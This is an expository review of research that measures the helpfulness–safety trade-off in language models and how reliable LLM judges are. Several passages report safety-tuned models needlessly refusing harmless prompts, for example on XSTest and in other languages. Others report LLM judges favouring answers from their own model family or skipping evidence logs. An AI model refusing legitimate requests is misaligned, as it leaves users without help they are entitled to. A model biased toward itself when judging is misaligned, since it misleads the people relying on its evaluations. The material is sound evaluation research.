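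A year later, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples to a model's training data was enough to make its answers substantially less harmful. They trained Meta's LLaMA-7B on 20,000 general instructions with written answers, then repeated the training with between 100 and 2,000 safety examples added. Most of these paired a harmful instruction with a refusal. Without them, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand.

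Adding safety examples did not measurably reduce general helpfulness. On 300 prompts from AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, ChatGPT preferred the original model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 30% of the time. This rose to 34% with 500 safety examples and 33% with 2,000, but the differences were within the margin of error. The model did become overcautious on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" With 2,000 safety examples, it needlessly refused or was similarly overcautious on more than half of the 50 XSTest prompts it was given.

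A question about shooting a photo can be answered usefully without harming anyone, so it requires no trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that their training data had too few harmless requests with alarming words. The model seems to have learned the form of a harmful request more than its content. For instance, safety examples written as questions protected it less against harmful instructions than examples written as instructions did.

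A model that cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones does face a trade-off overall, because refusing more of the requests that look alarming means turning away more photographers as well as more burglars. A model that tells them apart better can be both more helpful and safer, which may be why larger reward models improved on both of Anthropic's data sets.

### The mix of test requests

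Safety tuning appeared to preserve LLaMA's helpfulness on AlpacaEval but reduce it substantially on XSTest. A general-purpose reward model scored the safety-tuned versions higher than the original on most of the harmful test sets, but slightly lower on ordinary instructions.

An average over several kinds of request depends on their shares. Suppose a cautious model competes with a bolder one. On harmless requests it has a preference win rate of 45% and a safety win rate of 50%, and on harmful requests it has 30% and 90%. If $h$ is the share of harmful requests, its overall rates in per cent are

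$$p = 45-15h, \qquad s = 50+40h.$$

The cautious model's lead in combined win rate is $p+s-100$, or $25h-5$ points.

| Share of harmful requests | Preference win rate | Safety win rate | Lead in combined win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 50% | −5 points |
| 10% | 43.5% | 54% | −2.5 points |
| 20% | 42% | 58% | 0 |
| 50% | 37.5% | 70% | +7.5 points |
| 100% | 30% | 90% | +20 points |

When one request in ten is harmful, the two models look similar, with the less cautious one slightly ahead. If half the requests are harmful, the cautious model looks much safer, much less popular and better overall, even though each model's answers to individual requests are unchanged.

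No mix of harmless and harmful requests is right for every purpose. Harmful requests are a small part of most assistants' traffic, so a 90:10 mix is closer to what users experience. But a 500-request test with that mix has only 50 harmful requests, and the 95% margin of error on the cautious model's 90% safety win rate is about 8 points. A developer can avoid the problem by testing plenty of both kinds and publishing separate results, which readers can weight by the share of harmful requests they expect.

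Pooling harmless and harmful requests can also suggest a trade-off that appears in neither group. Suppose a new model is compared with an old one. On harmless requests, it wins 60% of comparisons on preference and 50% on safety. On harmful requests, it wins 50% on preference and 30% on safety. In an equal mix, it wins 55% on preference and 40% on safety, so it seems to trade safety for helpfulness. But it was no more preferred on the requests where it became less safe. Using the new model's answers for harmless requests and the old model's for harmful ones would keep the preference win rate at 55% and raise the safety win rate to 50%.

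In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) kept the models the same and changed the requests, to test whether safety training makes models less useful in some languages than in others. They compared four open models with modified copies that had largely lost the ability to refuse. The modification requires no further training. It finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts and removes it from the weights. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two answers was more useful, seeing each pair in both orders. The 300 prompts per language came from XSTest and two versions of OR-Bench, so all of them sounded risky but deserved an answer.

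Their measure, *safety cost*, is the win rate of the modified copy over the original. The table shows its average over the three prompt sets. The other languages are Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai.

| Model | Safety cost in English | Mean of five other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 points |
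| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between helpfulness and safety is consistently worse for users of languages other than English. That holds for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no average difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. They attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that has less effect outside English. However, Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to between 3% and 10% of harmful prompts in the other languages, compared with 7% in English, so any weakening of safety training outside English was slight.

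The researchers also repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions that would not normally trigger a refusal. Gemma's gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 6.2, and Qwen2.5's from 10.9 to −0.1. Because the models and the judge's prompt were unchanged, the kind of request accounts for most of the difference, and testing only everyday questions would have missed most of the gap.

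Counting refusals would also have missed part of the preference gap between the original models and their modified copies. On the hardest prompts, the original models' extra refusals explained most of the gap. On the other two sets they explained little, because both versions usually answered and the judge still often preferred the modified copy. When GPT-4.1 labelled the reasons for such verdicts, the most common were that the preferred answer was more usable or covered more. Length was also a factor, as the gap shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 among pairs of similar length.

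A "safety cost" of 17.5% means that the judge preferred the original Gemma to the modified copy by 82.5% to 17.5%. The judge was told to consider only usefulness, and the prompts were chosen to bring out needless refusals. The original, which had safety training, was also safer in English, giving unsafe answers to 5% of harmful prompts compared with the modified copy's 84%. Part of its lead probably comes from damage done by the modification, which lowered Gemma's average on ordinary multilingual tasks from 66.0 to 62.2.

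A second experiment avoided such damage. Yoon and colleagues trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 general examples, adding 20,000 English safety examples for one copy and 20,000 more general examples for the other. The judge preferred the copy without safety training 57.9% of the time in English, but only 41.6% of the time in four other languages. The English figure is better evidence that safety training itself makes the judge like a model's answers less, though again only for prompts that sound risky.

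### The question put to the judge

Even on a single request, the verdict depends on what the evaluator asks. Suppose a judge scores each answer as its helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times its harm. The detailed firing-circuit answer has a helpfulness of 4 and a harm of 2, and the cautious answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 0. The detailed answer wins if $4-2\lambda>3$, or $\lambda<½$. Asking which answer is more useful sets $\lambda$ to zero, so the detailed answer wins. If the evaluator asks only which is safer, the judge compares harm alone and picks the cautious answer. Asking which answer is "better", or which best balances helpfulness and safety, leaves the judge to choose $\lambda$.

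Medicine is a good field for examining that last kind of question, because doctors should consider safety when judging which answer is better. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons of answers to clinical questions by 13 language models. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them, and rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria that included harmlessness and accuracy. For about 5,200 comparisons, the researchers could compare a clinician's choice with the same clinician's ratings of both answers.

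The *contradiction rate* is the share of comparisons in which the clinician rated the chosen answer lower than the rejected one. For harmlessness, it was 4.0%. The *non-informativeness rate* is the share in which the clinician rated the chosen answer no higher than the rejected one, and it was 46.0%. The second rate includes both contradictions and ties, so the two answers tied in 42.0% of comparisons.

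| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Same rating | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

For single comparisons, these figures support a milder conclusion than Elhassan and colleagues' claim that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time (54 out of 58). Most of the 46% consists of pairs that they considered equally harmless, so there was no safety difference for a preference to reveal. The 93% may be somewhat too high, since a clinician who has just chosen an answer may be inclined to rate it well on everything.

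Clinicians who almost always choose the safer answer can still rank the less safe model first if many pairs of answers are equally safe. Suppose models A and B are compared 100 times, and their answers are equally safe in 42 of the comparisons. Clinicians prefer A in all 42 because it writes more clearly. In the other 58, A is safer in 20 and B in 38, and clinicians choose the safer answer 93% of the time. A then wins about 63 of the 100 comparisons on preference, but its safety win rate is 41%, counting each tie as half a win.

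Something like this may have happened in the study's rankings. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, received a failing harmlessness rating (−1 or −2) 18.0% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, which ranked second from last on preference, failed 6.8% of the time. But the models did not answer the same questions, so the mix of questions could also explain the difference. Only models that accept images received the heart trace (ECG) cases, where answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy 89.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare models directly.

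The researchers also tried to work out what clinicians were rewarding. They fitted statistical models that predict the choice from different features of the two answers, and scored each model on a scale where 0 means the features do not help. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551, differences in length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588, and all the features together scored 0.731. The researchers describe length, clarity and completeness as surface features that slightly outweigh safety. But the margin is small, and the two groups overlap heavily, since their separate scores add up to far more than 0.731. Completeness may also affect safety, because an incomplete answer may leave out a warning sign.

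Signs of refusal, or of sending the patient to a doctor or emergency care, explained almost nothing (0.0002). Only a few per cent of the answers contained such a sign, too few to account for many choices, so this result does not show that clinicians are indifferent to refusals.

Two other studies checked whether people and LLM judges agree about refusals. Yoon and colleagues asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to judge about 100 of their pairs. Cohen's kappa for agreement with GPT-5-mini was between 0.63 and 0.66, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The person and the LLM judge picked opposite winners in only 20 of the 292 verdicts. Their other disagreements were over whether to call a tie. People therefore seem to share the LLM judge's view of unhelpful answers to harmless prompts.

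In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2026), Janiak, Moska and colleagues report even closer agreement between three expert annotators and an LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B. Agreement was 100% on needless refusals and 98.4% on harmful requests that a model had wrongly answered, compared with 63.2% on whether an answer was concise. If needless refusals are rare, the raw percentage overstates how well the judge detects them, because a judge that always answered "no" would still agree with the annotators almost every time. Both studies also concentrate on mistakes, so they do not show whether people and LLM judges give the same credit to a justified refusal, which matters a great deal for a preference win rate on harmful requests.

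### When helpfulness and safety rise together

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, report a result that suggests training a model for helpfulness or safety does not always damage the other. Their paper is mainly about robots and self-driving cars, but it includes a preliminary experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model. They trained the model with each of four methods and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the answers.

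| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| PbCRL (their own method) | 80.7% | 82.1% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, presumably used here to maximize reward with no limit on harm. It still won 60.7% of comparisons on harmlessness. If there were no ties, the bounds on the combined win rate imply that PPO's answer was both more helpful and less harmful in at least 33% of comparisons, and perhaps in as many as 61%. The other three methods learn some form of safety constraint, and all four methods rank in the same order in both columns.

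A model with one billion parameters probably starts well inside the frontier, with many answers muddled enough to score poorly on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Almost any competent training would then improve both. The gap between PPO and PbCRL also suggests that training on reward alone missed much of the possible safety gain, since adding a constraint raised harmlessness by 21 points without reducing helpfulness. Alternatively, the LLM judge may simply favour well-written answers whatever the question. The experiment is too small to rule that out, and it may have little bearing on large models that have already had extensive safety training.

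In a paper for a student workshop at the EACL conference in March 2026, Janiak and colleagues compared training methods on more than two qualities. They started from one LLaMA-7B model trained on written examples (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and trained copies of it with DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO, all on the same mixture of general and safety data. KTO learns from single answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary training on written examples. "Best of 16" leaves the model unchanged and picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The table covers requests from sources not used in the safety or instruction training, with a fairly high setting for randomness.

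| Method | Harmful requests answered (BeaverTails) | Harmful requests answered (DataAdvisor) | Harmless requests refused (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.1% | 91.3% | 1.4% |
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| PPO | 17.9% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.9% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 1.7% |
| Best of 16 | 45.3% | 73.9% | 1.5% |

No method was best on every measure, and ranking them by safety, factuality or brevity would give three different orders. DPO and PPO were the safest, while DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers on unfamiliar requests. DPO was the best at offering an acceptable alternative when it refused, but its answers were long. PPO best balanced offering alternatives with being brief.

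That is weaker evidence of a conflict between helpfulness and safety than it may seem, because DPO did well on both factuality and safety and gave up brevity. It answered harmful BeaverTails requests at a rate 47 percentage points lower than SFT, and its refusal rate on harmless ones was less than one point higher. However, AlpacaEval contains ordinary instructions, on which the safety-tuned LLaMA also showed no loss. XSTest prompts might have shown a larger loss. Janiak and colleagues saw a hint of this during training, when needless refusals rose steeply if they let PPO move too far from its starting model. They strengthened the KL penalty to prevent it. Anthropic's over-trained policies had shown a similar pattern four years earlier.

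### Finding out whether a trade-off is real

A request involves a trade-off if judges who are asked clear, separate questions about usefulness and harm still find one answer more useful and the other less harmful, and no better answer is available. Most published win rates don't establish this, because they compare only one answer from each of two models, and a better answer may exist that neither model gave.

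A developer can look for that third answer by having both models write a few dozen more answers to each request with a split verdict, and having the same judges score them all. If one answer is as useful as the preferred one and as safe as the safer one, the models could have avoided the split, and better training might teach them to. If repeated searches find no such answer, the conflict is probably real for these models, although a more capable model might still avoid it. With so many answers, some will score well only because a judge made an error, so a person should check the highest-scoring ones.

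On requests like "Where can I shoot a photo?", the search should succeed almost at once. On a plainly malicious request, the result would depend mostly on the preference judge's instructions, since a judge told to value only usefulness will prefer compliance to any refusal. The firing-circuit request is harder. More samples might well produce a better checklist than GPT-5's, but any current and battery voltage that work for the fireworks crew will also work for someone who intends harm.

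## How much judges disagree about the same answers

A split between preference and safety means less if a second safety judge would have reversed the first one's verdict. Some kinds of disagreement between judges distort a comparison of models more than others. Suppose one judge finds that Ash, Birch and Cedar give unsafe answers 1%, 6% and 22% of the time. A stricter judge might report 5%, 14% and 35%, which changes the *level* of harm but leaves the models in the same order. A third judge might report 7%, 6% and 22%, which changes the *order* and makes Birch the safest. A fourth could report the same rates as the first but flag different answers. Those two judges would disagree only about *single answers*, which the rates would not show.

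### Measuring agreement

Suppose two judges each flag 100 of 1,000 answers as unsafe, and 50 of their flags fall on the same answers. They also agree on the 850 answers that neither flags, so they agree on 90% of the total. Yet each judge rejects half of the other's flags. Most of the agreement comes from flags being rare. Two judges that each flagged 10% of answers at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

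$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each judge uses each label. Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. A negative kappa means that two judges agree less often than chance would produce.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If the two judges each flagged 500 of the 1,000 answers and still disagreed about 100, they would again agree 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.80. A kappa from a test with few harmful answers is therefore not comparable with one from a test where half the answers are harmful.

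*Fleiss' kappa* and *Krippendorff's alpha* make similar corrections for more than two judges, and alpha also works for scores on a scale. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six LLM judges whether GPT-4o-mini's answers were safe. On English requests about subjects such as violence and crime, pairs of judges agreed 92% of the time and alpha was 0.60. On requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, they agreed 74% of the time but alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe, reasoning that a language model should not give such advice, and the other judges mostly did not. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called every answer unsafe, two-thirds of the pairs would agree, but alpha would be −0.2.

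Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 LLM judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, a judge with "85% agreement" had a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of about 0.48. If two labels were equally common, that correction would reduce 85% to only about 0.70. The rest of the drop presumably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively better, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to twentieth.

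A *rank correlation* measures agreement about order. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of models:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both judges put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Six models make 15 pairs, so a single reversal gives a tau of 0.87. Spearman's rho correlates the positions in the two rankings instead. Both ignore strictness, so researchers can use them to check whether judges differ only in level. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, applied this check to three judges' scores for individual answers. The rank correlations were almost identical to the alphas, so the judges with low agreement also disagreed about which answers were better.

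### How random errors shrink a win rate

Some disagreement is plain error. Suppose a model deserves to win a share $w$ of comparisons, and the judge reverses a fraction $e$ of all verdicts at random. The model keeps $w(1-e)$ of its deserved wins and gains $(1-w)e$ that it did not deserve, so its observed win rate is

$$w(1-e)+(1-w)e = w(1-2e)+e.$$

If a judge picks the wrong answer with probability $e=0.2$, a true win rate of 70% is measured as 62% on average. The lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12, so the evaluator needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect the lead equally reliably. The winner stays the same as long as $e$ is below one half and is the same for every model.

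If the preference judge and the safety judge both have error rate $e$, the lead in combined win rate, $p+s-1$, is multiplied by $1-2e$. If their errors are independent, the covariance between their verdicts is multiplied by $(1-2e)^2$. At $e=0.2$, 60% of the lead remains but only 36% of the covariance, so error-prone judges can make preference and safety look almost unrelated.

Random judging errors inflate the measured rate of rare harms. If 2% of a model's answers are unsafe and the judge misclassifies 5% of all answers at random, it will flag 6.8% as unsafe, and nearly three-quarters of those flags will be false alarms.

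Evaluators can estimate the random part of $e$ by asking a judge the same question twice. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLM judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time with randomness turned off, and as little as 70% of the time at a common higher setting. If errors are independent, a judge repeats itself with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$, so $e$ is less than 0.03 in the first case and up to about 0.18 in the second. But repetition cannot reveal an error that the judge makes every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for repeatability while favouring one position by more than ten percentage points.

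A low kappa alone does not establish that judges have different standards, because random error also lowers kappa. Two judges that apply the same standard but each randomly reverse 20% of verdicts agree 68% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.36 if true wins and losses are equally common. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, and some of their disagreement was systematic: judges that score how far an answer complies with a harmful request differed from classifiers that look for listed categories of harm. Running more comparisons averages out random errors but does not reduce differences in standards.

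### One judge, twelve prompts

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its instructions. Six models each answered 400 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every answer under 12 prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in the request. Six told the judge to examine the answer claim by claim, and six told it to assess the answer as a whole. Within each six, three prompts gave the judge the persona of a safety expert and three did not. The three prompts in each of the resulting four groups differed only in surface wording. The judge returned about 28,800 verdicts, and Zhang excluded the 4.6% that a program could not read.

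| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Largest change from rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 14 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 11 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2 points |

DeepSeek's harmful rate varied by 24.2 points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7) even though its answers and the judge model stayed the same. Most of the difference came from rewording the judge's system prompt. The rate was 17.8% when the prompt began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses" and 35.1% when it began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses".

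Copyright requests account for most of the variation between prompts. They make up a quarter of the test, and their harmful rate changed by 39.6 points depending on the prompt. No other category changed by more than 5.4 points, and chemical and biological requests changed by 4.3. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright alone can explain about 10 points of that 12-point range. The judge's verdicts were much less consistent on whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful than on whether instructions for a weapon are.

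The same judge model, using the same definition of harm, often disagreed with itself about single answers when the prompt changed, with an average kappa of 0.62 between two prompts. Its rankings of the models were more consistent, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, or less than one reversal among the 15 pairs of models.

Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often any two prompts ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened with GLM-5 and Sonnet in 83.6% of resamples, Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%. These percentages make the ranking look less stable than it was, because a different order under just one of the 12 prompts is enough to count as a reversal. On the full set of requests, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet under nine prompts, a lower one under two, and the same rate under one. Sonnet's rate was higher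 than Kimi's under 11 prompts. DeepSeek was the least safe model under every prompt. Zhang describes MiniMax's place as the safest model as equally stable, but MiniMax and GPT-4.1 switched order in 51.5% of resamples.

A supplementary experiment used three judge models. Average kappa fell to 0.47 and average tau to 0.74. However, Zhang gave each judge different prompts. Sonnet received the first two wordings of the claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax the first two wordings of the whole-answer prompts, and GLM-5 the third wording of every prompt. The average harmful rate was highest with GLM-5, at 14.2%, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax, but the different prompts might have caused the gap.

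The main experiment helps separate the two explanations because Sonnet judged all 12 prompts in it. Sonnet's average harmful rate was about 17.0% with GLM-5's prompts, so GLM-5 was the more lenient judge, and about 11.6% with MiniMax's prompts. Replacing Sonnet therefore lowered the average by about 3 points in both cases, whereas changing Sonnet's prompt shifted it by up to 12 points.

Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot identify the most accurate prompt. Sonnet also judged its own answers alongside those of the other five models. The appendix gives GLM-5's swing as 6.4 points, but the main results give 18.6, and the paper does not explain the difference.

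### When the definition of safety changes

An incidental rewording can double a harmful rate, but judges often barely respond to a new definition of harm. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a standard safety policy and then two altered versions. One version treated every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a question about where to find support for self-harm. On a multilingual set of prompts, following the new policies would have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the judges changed about 5% on average. Removing the policy altogether made almost no difference to how accurately they applied the standard one.

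The judges could follow an unusual rule. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most classified every sports example correctly. But some, including the Claude models, misclassified between 15% and 45% of the material that was harmful in the ordinary sense and unrelated to sport. In another test, the researchers kept the altered policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". The share of verdicts that changed more than doubled, but it was still smaller than the policies required. The researchers conclude that safety training gives judges their own boundary, and that the word "unsafe" makes them revert to it. Most of these tests had the judges classify users' requests, but the researchers report consistent results for models' answers.

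These results are compatible with Zhang's if safety training gives a judge clear limits for familiar harms but vague ones for copyright. Incidental wording would then affect its verdicts most on copyright, and a written policy would affect them least on familiar harms. A high kappa between two judges doesn't necessarily mean that either is applying the developer's policy, since they may agree because their makers trained them on similar ideas of safety.

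### When most pairs tie on safety

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator picked a winner or declared a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Annotators declared a tie on overall quality for 13.8% of pairs and on safety for 94.6%, which left only about 120 pairs where they judged one answer safer.

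The 12 LLM judges declared far fewer ties than people did. A baseline that always gave the most common human label matched people 66.0% of the time across the five criteria, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, at 68.8%. Accuracy makes such a baseline look better than it is when ties are common, so the researchers also used *macro-F1*, which measures how well a judge recovers each label ("A", "B" and "tie") and gives the three equal weight. On safety, only four of the 12 judges beat the score of 39.4 that a judge would get by always answering "tie", and the best reached 46.1. In Yoruba, three judges matched the human safety label 6% of the time because they almost always named a winner.

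A safety win rate from such a judge comes mostly from choices between answers that people consider equally safe, so length or position bias can decide the result. Averaged over all criteria, only 64.8% of the judges' verdicts stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

The researchers also ranked the judges by their agreement with people under three versions of the judging prompt. The same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion, and Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.59. A developer who picks a judge by its agreement with people may therefore get a different "best" judge after rewriting the prompt.

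Agreement between judges is not good evidence that they are right. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, with an average kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28. When one of the five was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, compared with 38% overall.

*PRIMEAPE* has one annotator's label per pair, so part of the gap may be ordinary disagreement between people. Its guidelines also excluded refusals, and its instructions are mostly everyday requests, so ties would presumably be less common on dual-use requests like the firing-circuit one. For everyday requests, the 94.6% is a reason not to read much into a safety win rate of 55%.

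### Leniency and self-preference

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model or related ones. Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 combinations of judge and related model and found self-preference in nine. In those nine, the judge chose the related model's answers 5 to 11 percentage points more often than human labels and other judges' behaviour would predict. The average effect was 5.7 points for overall quality and 1.7 for safety, so on these requests it would distort a preference win rate more than a safety win rate.

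Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, studied a kind of safety that is harder to judge. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models wrote 3,000 messages in scripted mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. One model from each family then scored every message, including its own family's, from 0 to 5 on six criteria. All three judges received the same instructions. The table shows each judge's average overall score and the share of relevant messages it scored as failures.

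| Judge | Average score | Failures in handling a crisis | Failures to keep boundaries | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.67 | 30.8% | 19.5% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4.05 | 26.7% | 28.6% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.56 | 9.7% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

A judge that added the same amount to every score would not change the models' ranking. It could still miss most of the dangerous answers, because an answer counts as a failure only if its score falls below a fixed threshold. In one conversation, Gemini gave full marks for crisis handling to a warm reply that offered no resources to a user at immediate risk of self-harm and did not involve a parent who was present.

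Gemini gave its own family's messages an average score of 4.14, while the other two judges averaged 3.16 on the same messages. Keeman and Keeman call the difference a self-preference premium of 0.99 points. However, Gemini also scored the other families' messages higher than the other judges did. Each family wrote a third of the messages, so the overall averages imply a gap of about 0.56 points. Subtracting that gap leaves a premium of about 0.43. Gemini also scored its own family lower than the other two families, whose messages it gave an average of about 4.77.

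The same correction reverses the result for Claude, which Keeman and Keeman describe as mildly self-critical because it scored its own family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. Claude scored everyone else's messages about 0.89 points lower than those judges did, so relative to its usual strictness it favoured its own family by about 0.77 points. Neither corrected figure is a clean measure of favouritism, because the families' messages differed in quality and judges have less room to differ on very good messages, whose scores cluster near 5.

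The judges agreed much more on whether a message involved a crisis (alpha = 0.80) than on how empathetic the reply was (alpha = 0.24). A psychologist who had helped design the test also scored a sample of the messages, and gave much lower marks than the judges to some replies that were warm but had little substance. Gemini's scores for crisis handling were on average 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's, but that comparison rests on about 11 messages and one person's opinion.

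*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study of answers to users showing signs of psychosis. A Gemini model agreed most closely with a human consensus, with a kappa of 0.75, followed by Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. For single criteria, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A judge's good performance on one safety test is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, even in a related field.

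### Comparisons that survive a change of judge

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), most comparisons held when the judge changed. The researchers wanted to train reward models to favour legal answers based on the documents provided. Four language models each answered 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, using six different sets of passages per question. Half of the sets lacked the passage that contained the answer. An LLM judge labelled whether each of the 2,400 responses attempted an answer and, if so, whether it was faithful to the passages, correct and complete.

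A fixed rule then turned these labels into preferences. If the evidence was missing, a response that declined to answer beat one that gave an answer. Otherwise, the rule compared the two responses on the four labels in order, and the first difference decided the winner. This produced 1,220 pairs with a winner. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from three other judges' labels, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed.

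The result depends heavily on the 957 pairs in which one model answered and the other declined. Of these, 99.8% kept the same winner, while by subtraction only about 62% of the remaining 263 pairs did. On faithfulness to the passages, the judges agreed 84% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. The check does not cover the 2,380 comparisons in which the original judge saw no difference, and no lawyer reviewed the labels.

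Whether a model declined is easy to see in the text, and judges agree about it in other studies too. For violent requests, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found an alpha of 0.90 on whether an answer was a refusal, compared with 0.60 on whether it was safe. Hasan and Biswas's two judges reported nearly equal refusal rates but unsafe-answer rates that differed tenfold. Comparisons of refusal rates are therefore likely to hold with a new judge, but comparisons of how much harm is in partial answers may not. Safe-completion training encourages these partial answers.

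Large effects can also hold up when the judge changes. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that a safety-trained model gave harmless responses to 98% to 100% of attacks according to GPT-4o-mini, and to 93% to 96% according to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under either judge, the model resisted nearly all the attacks. Kappa would be close to zero here because GPT-4o-mini flagged almost no responses as harmful, so a low kappa does not always undermine a conclusion. But the choice of judge could still change whether this model ranks above or below a rival with a rate of 97%.

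*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests AI agents on risky third-party add-ons, used three judges to score the same runs. The judges ranked the models in broadly the same order. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistently more permissive, often treating a failed attempt at a forbidden action as harmless although its instructions said to count it. Gemini 3 Flash often did not open the files that recorded what the agent had done. It used no tools in 64.5% of its completed judgements, so it was frequently judging from only the instructions and a description of the task. Evaluators can find this kind of fault by reading the judge's logs, but from kappa, a measure of agreement, they would learn only that something was wrong.

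Harmful rates measured with different judges or prompts are a poor basis for ranking models. DeepSeek was less safe than Sonnet under all 12 of Zhang's prompts, yet its lowest harmful rate (13.3%) is well below Sonnet's highest (21.9%). A reader who found these two figures in separate reports would wrongly rank DeepSeek as safer. A fair comparison needs the same judge and prompt for both models, and even then a lead of a few points may disappear if the prompt is reworded.

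A developer can test a close result by rescoring the same answers with several judges and prompts, including a judge not used in training, and publishing the gap between the models' scores under each. If the new model leads under some and the old one under others, the test has not established which is safer, however small the margin of error under any one judge. People who read the disputed answers can often tell whether a judge made a mistake, but some disputes will remain because people weigh the harms differently.

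## Training against one judge and testing with others

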